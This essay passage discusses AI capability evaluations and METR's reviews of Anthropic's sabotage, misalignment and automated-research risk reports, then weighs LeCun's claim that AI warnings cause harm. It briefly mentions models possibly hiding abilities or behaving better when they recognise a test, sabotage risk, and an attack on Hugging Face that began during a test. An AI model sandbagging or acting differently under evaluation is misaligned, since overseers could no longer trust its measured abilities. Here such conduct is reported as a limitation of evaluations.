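Evaluations can also lead companies to act, because companies set thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take more precautions. On 7 August OpenAI said that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model because of the model's progress in programming and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed a threshold that OpenAI calls "critical".

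### Reassurance with an expiry date

Capability evaluations apply to particular models at a particular time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low, and said the argument would apply to later models only if they stayed within stated limits. A year later, Anthropic rated the related risk of misalignment "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research.

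| Review published | Models covered | Risk | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage | Anthropic: very low, but not negligible |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | Misalignment | Anthropic: low; METR agrees as a best guess |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | Automated AI research | METR: catastrophic risk low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

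The models were not yet a catastrophic risk, in METR's view, but they may have reached the point at which Anthropic had said in advance that it should start to worry.

These conclusions also go out of date quickly. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons would have been about two and a half times as long in early December as in July. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models' relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case even a steady trend would be a poor basis for predicting them.

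Evaluations have other weaknesses. A model might hide its abilities or behave better because it recognises a test, and Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its report. Companies also control much of the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although METR says Anthropic did not remove anything. The tests can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began during one.

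### Whether the warnings do harm

LeCun also accuses people who warn about AI of causing harm themselves. In May, he gave Axios the example of high school students depressed by predictions of lost jobs and extinction. In October, he told Forlini that when Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, say AI could kill everyone, it is "incredibly destructive for everybody", including a terrified public.

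He put much of the blame on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid particular attention to AI risk. He said its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, made a related complaint that month. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says that letting such ideas dominate public debate harms young people and the development of technology.

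Some people are certainly distressed. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. The number of teenagers affected is much harder to estimate. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, points out that no research shows how warnings about jobs affect high school students. Angelo also cites a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The poll doesn't show how much of this was due to warnings about extinction, and some of these people may just have been worried about finding work.

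LeCun has given conflicting accounts of why executives issue warnings. In May, talking mainly about jobs, he said chief executives had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If it is such bad marketing, the executives are more likely to believe what they say. LeCun also called Amodei "deluded", which implies he thinks Amodei is sincere.

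Amodei had answered critics in a July 2025 podcast interview (Fortune, 2025). He said being called a doomer made him angry. His father had died of an illness that became much easier to treat a few years later, so he understood the harm that delaying a useful technology could do. He saw warning about the risks as part of getting the benefits.

Bengio's example also suggests that warning about AI need not lead to despair. In January 2026 he still warned about the dangers, but said that his research on a possible way to make AI safe had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

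The distress that LeCun describes is a good reason to explain risks carefully, especially to teenagers, and to say how uncertain they are, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are false. People are suffering needlessly if the danger is negligible, but keeping quiet could do far more harm if it is serious. Judging the charge therefore requires first deciding how serious the danger is, which LeCun and his critics disagree about.

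### Opposing alarm without the cat

The best-known opponents of alarm in autumn 2026 used other arguments. Bessent talked about the responsibility of managers, and Jordan about science fiction. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Hong (2026) presents Huang as the leading opponent of fears about extinction and reports that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further break-ins by agents. Because Nvidia sells protection against AI agents, it has little reason to describe them as less capable than a cat.

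LeCun came closest to the old comparison when he said in Seoul that AI was not smart enough to take control. He also returned to his analogy with jets, which he had used in 2023 to argue for waiting to regulate. This time he said developing AI would be safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards.
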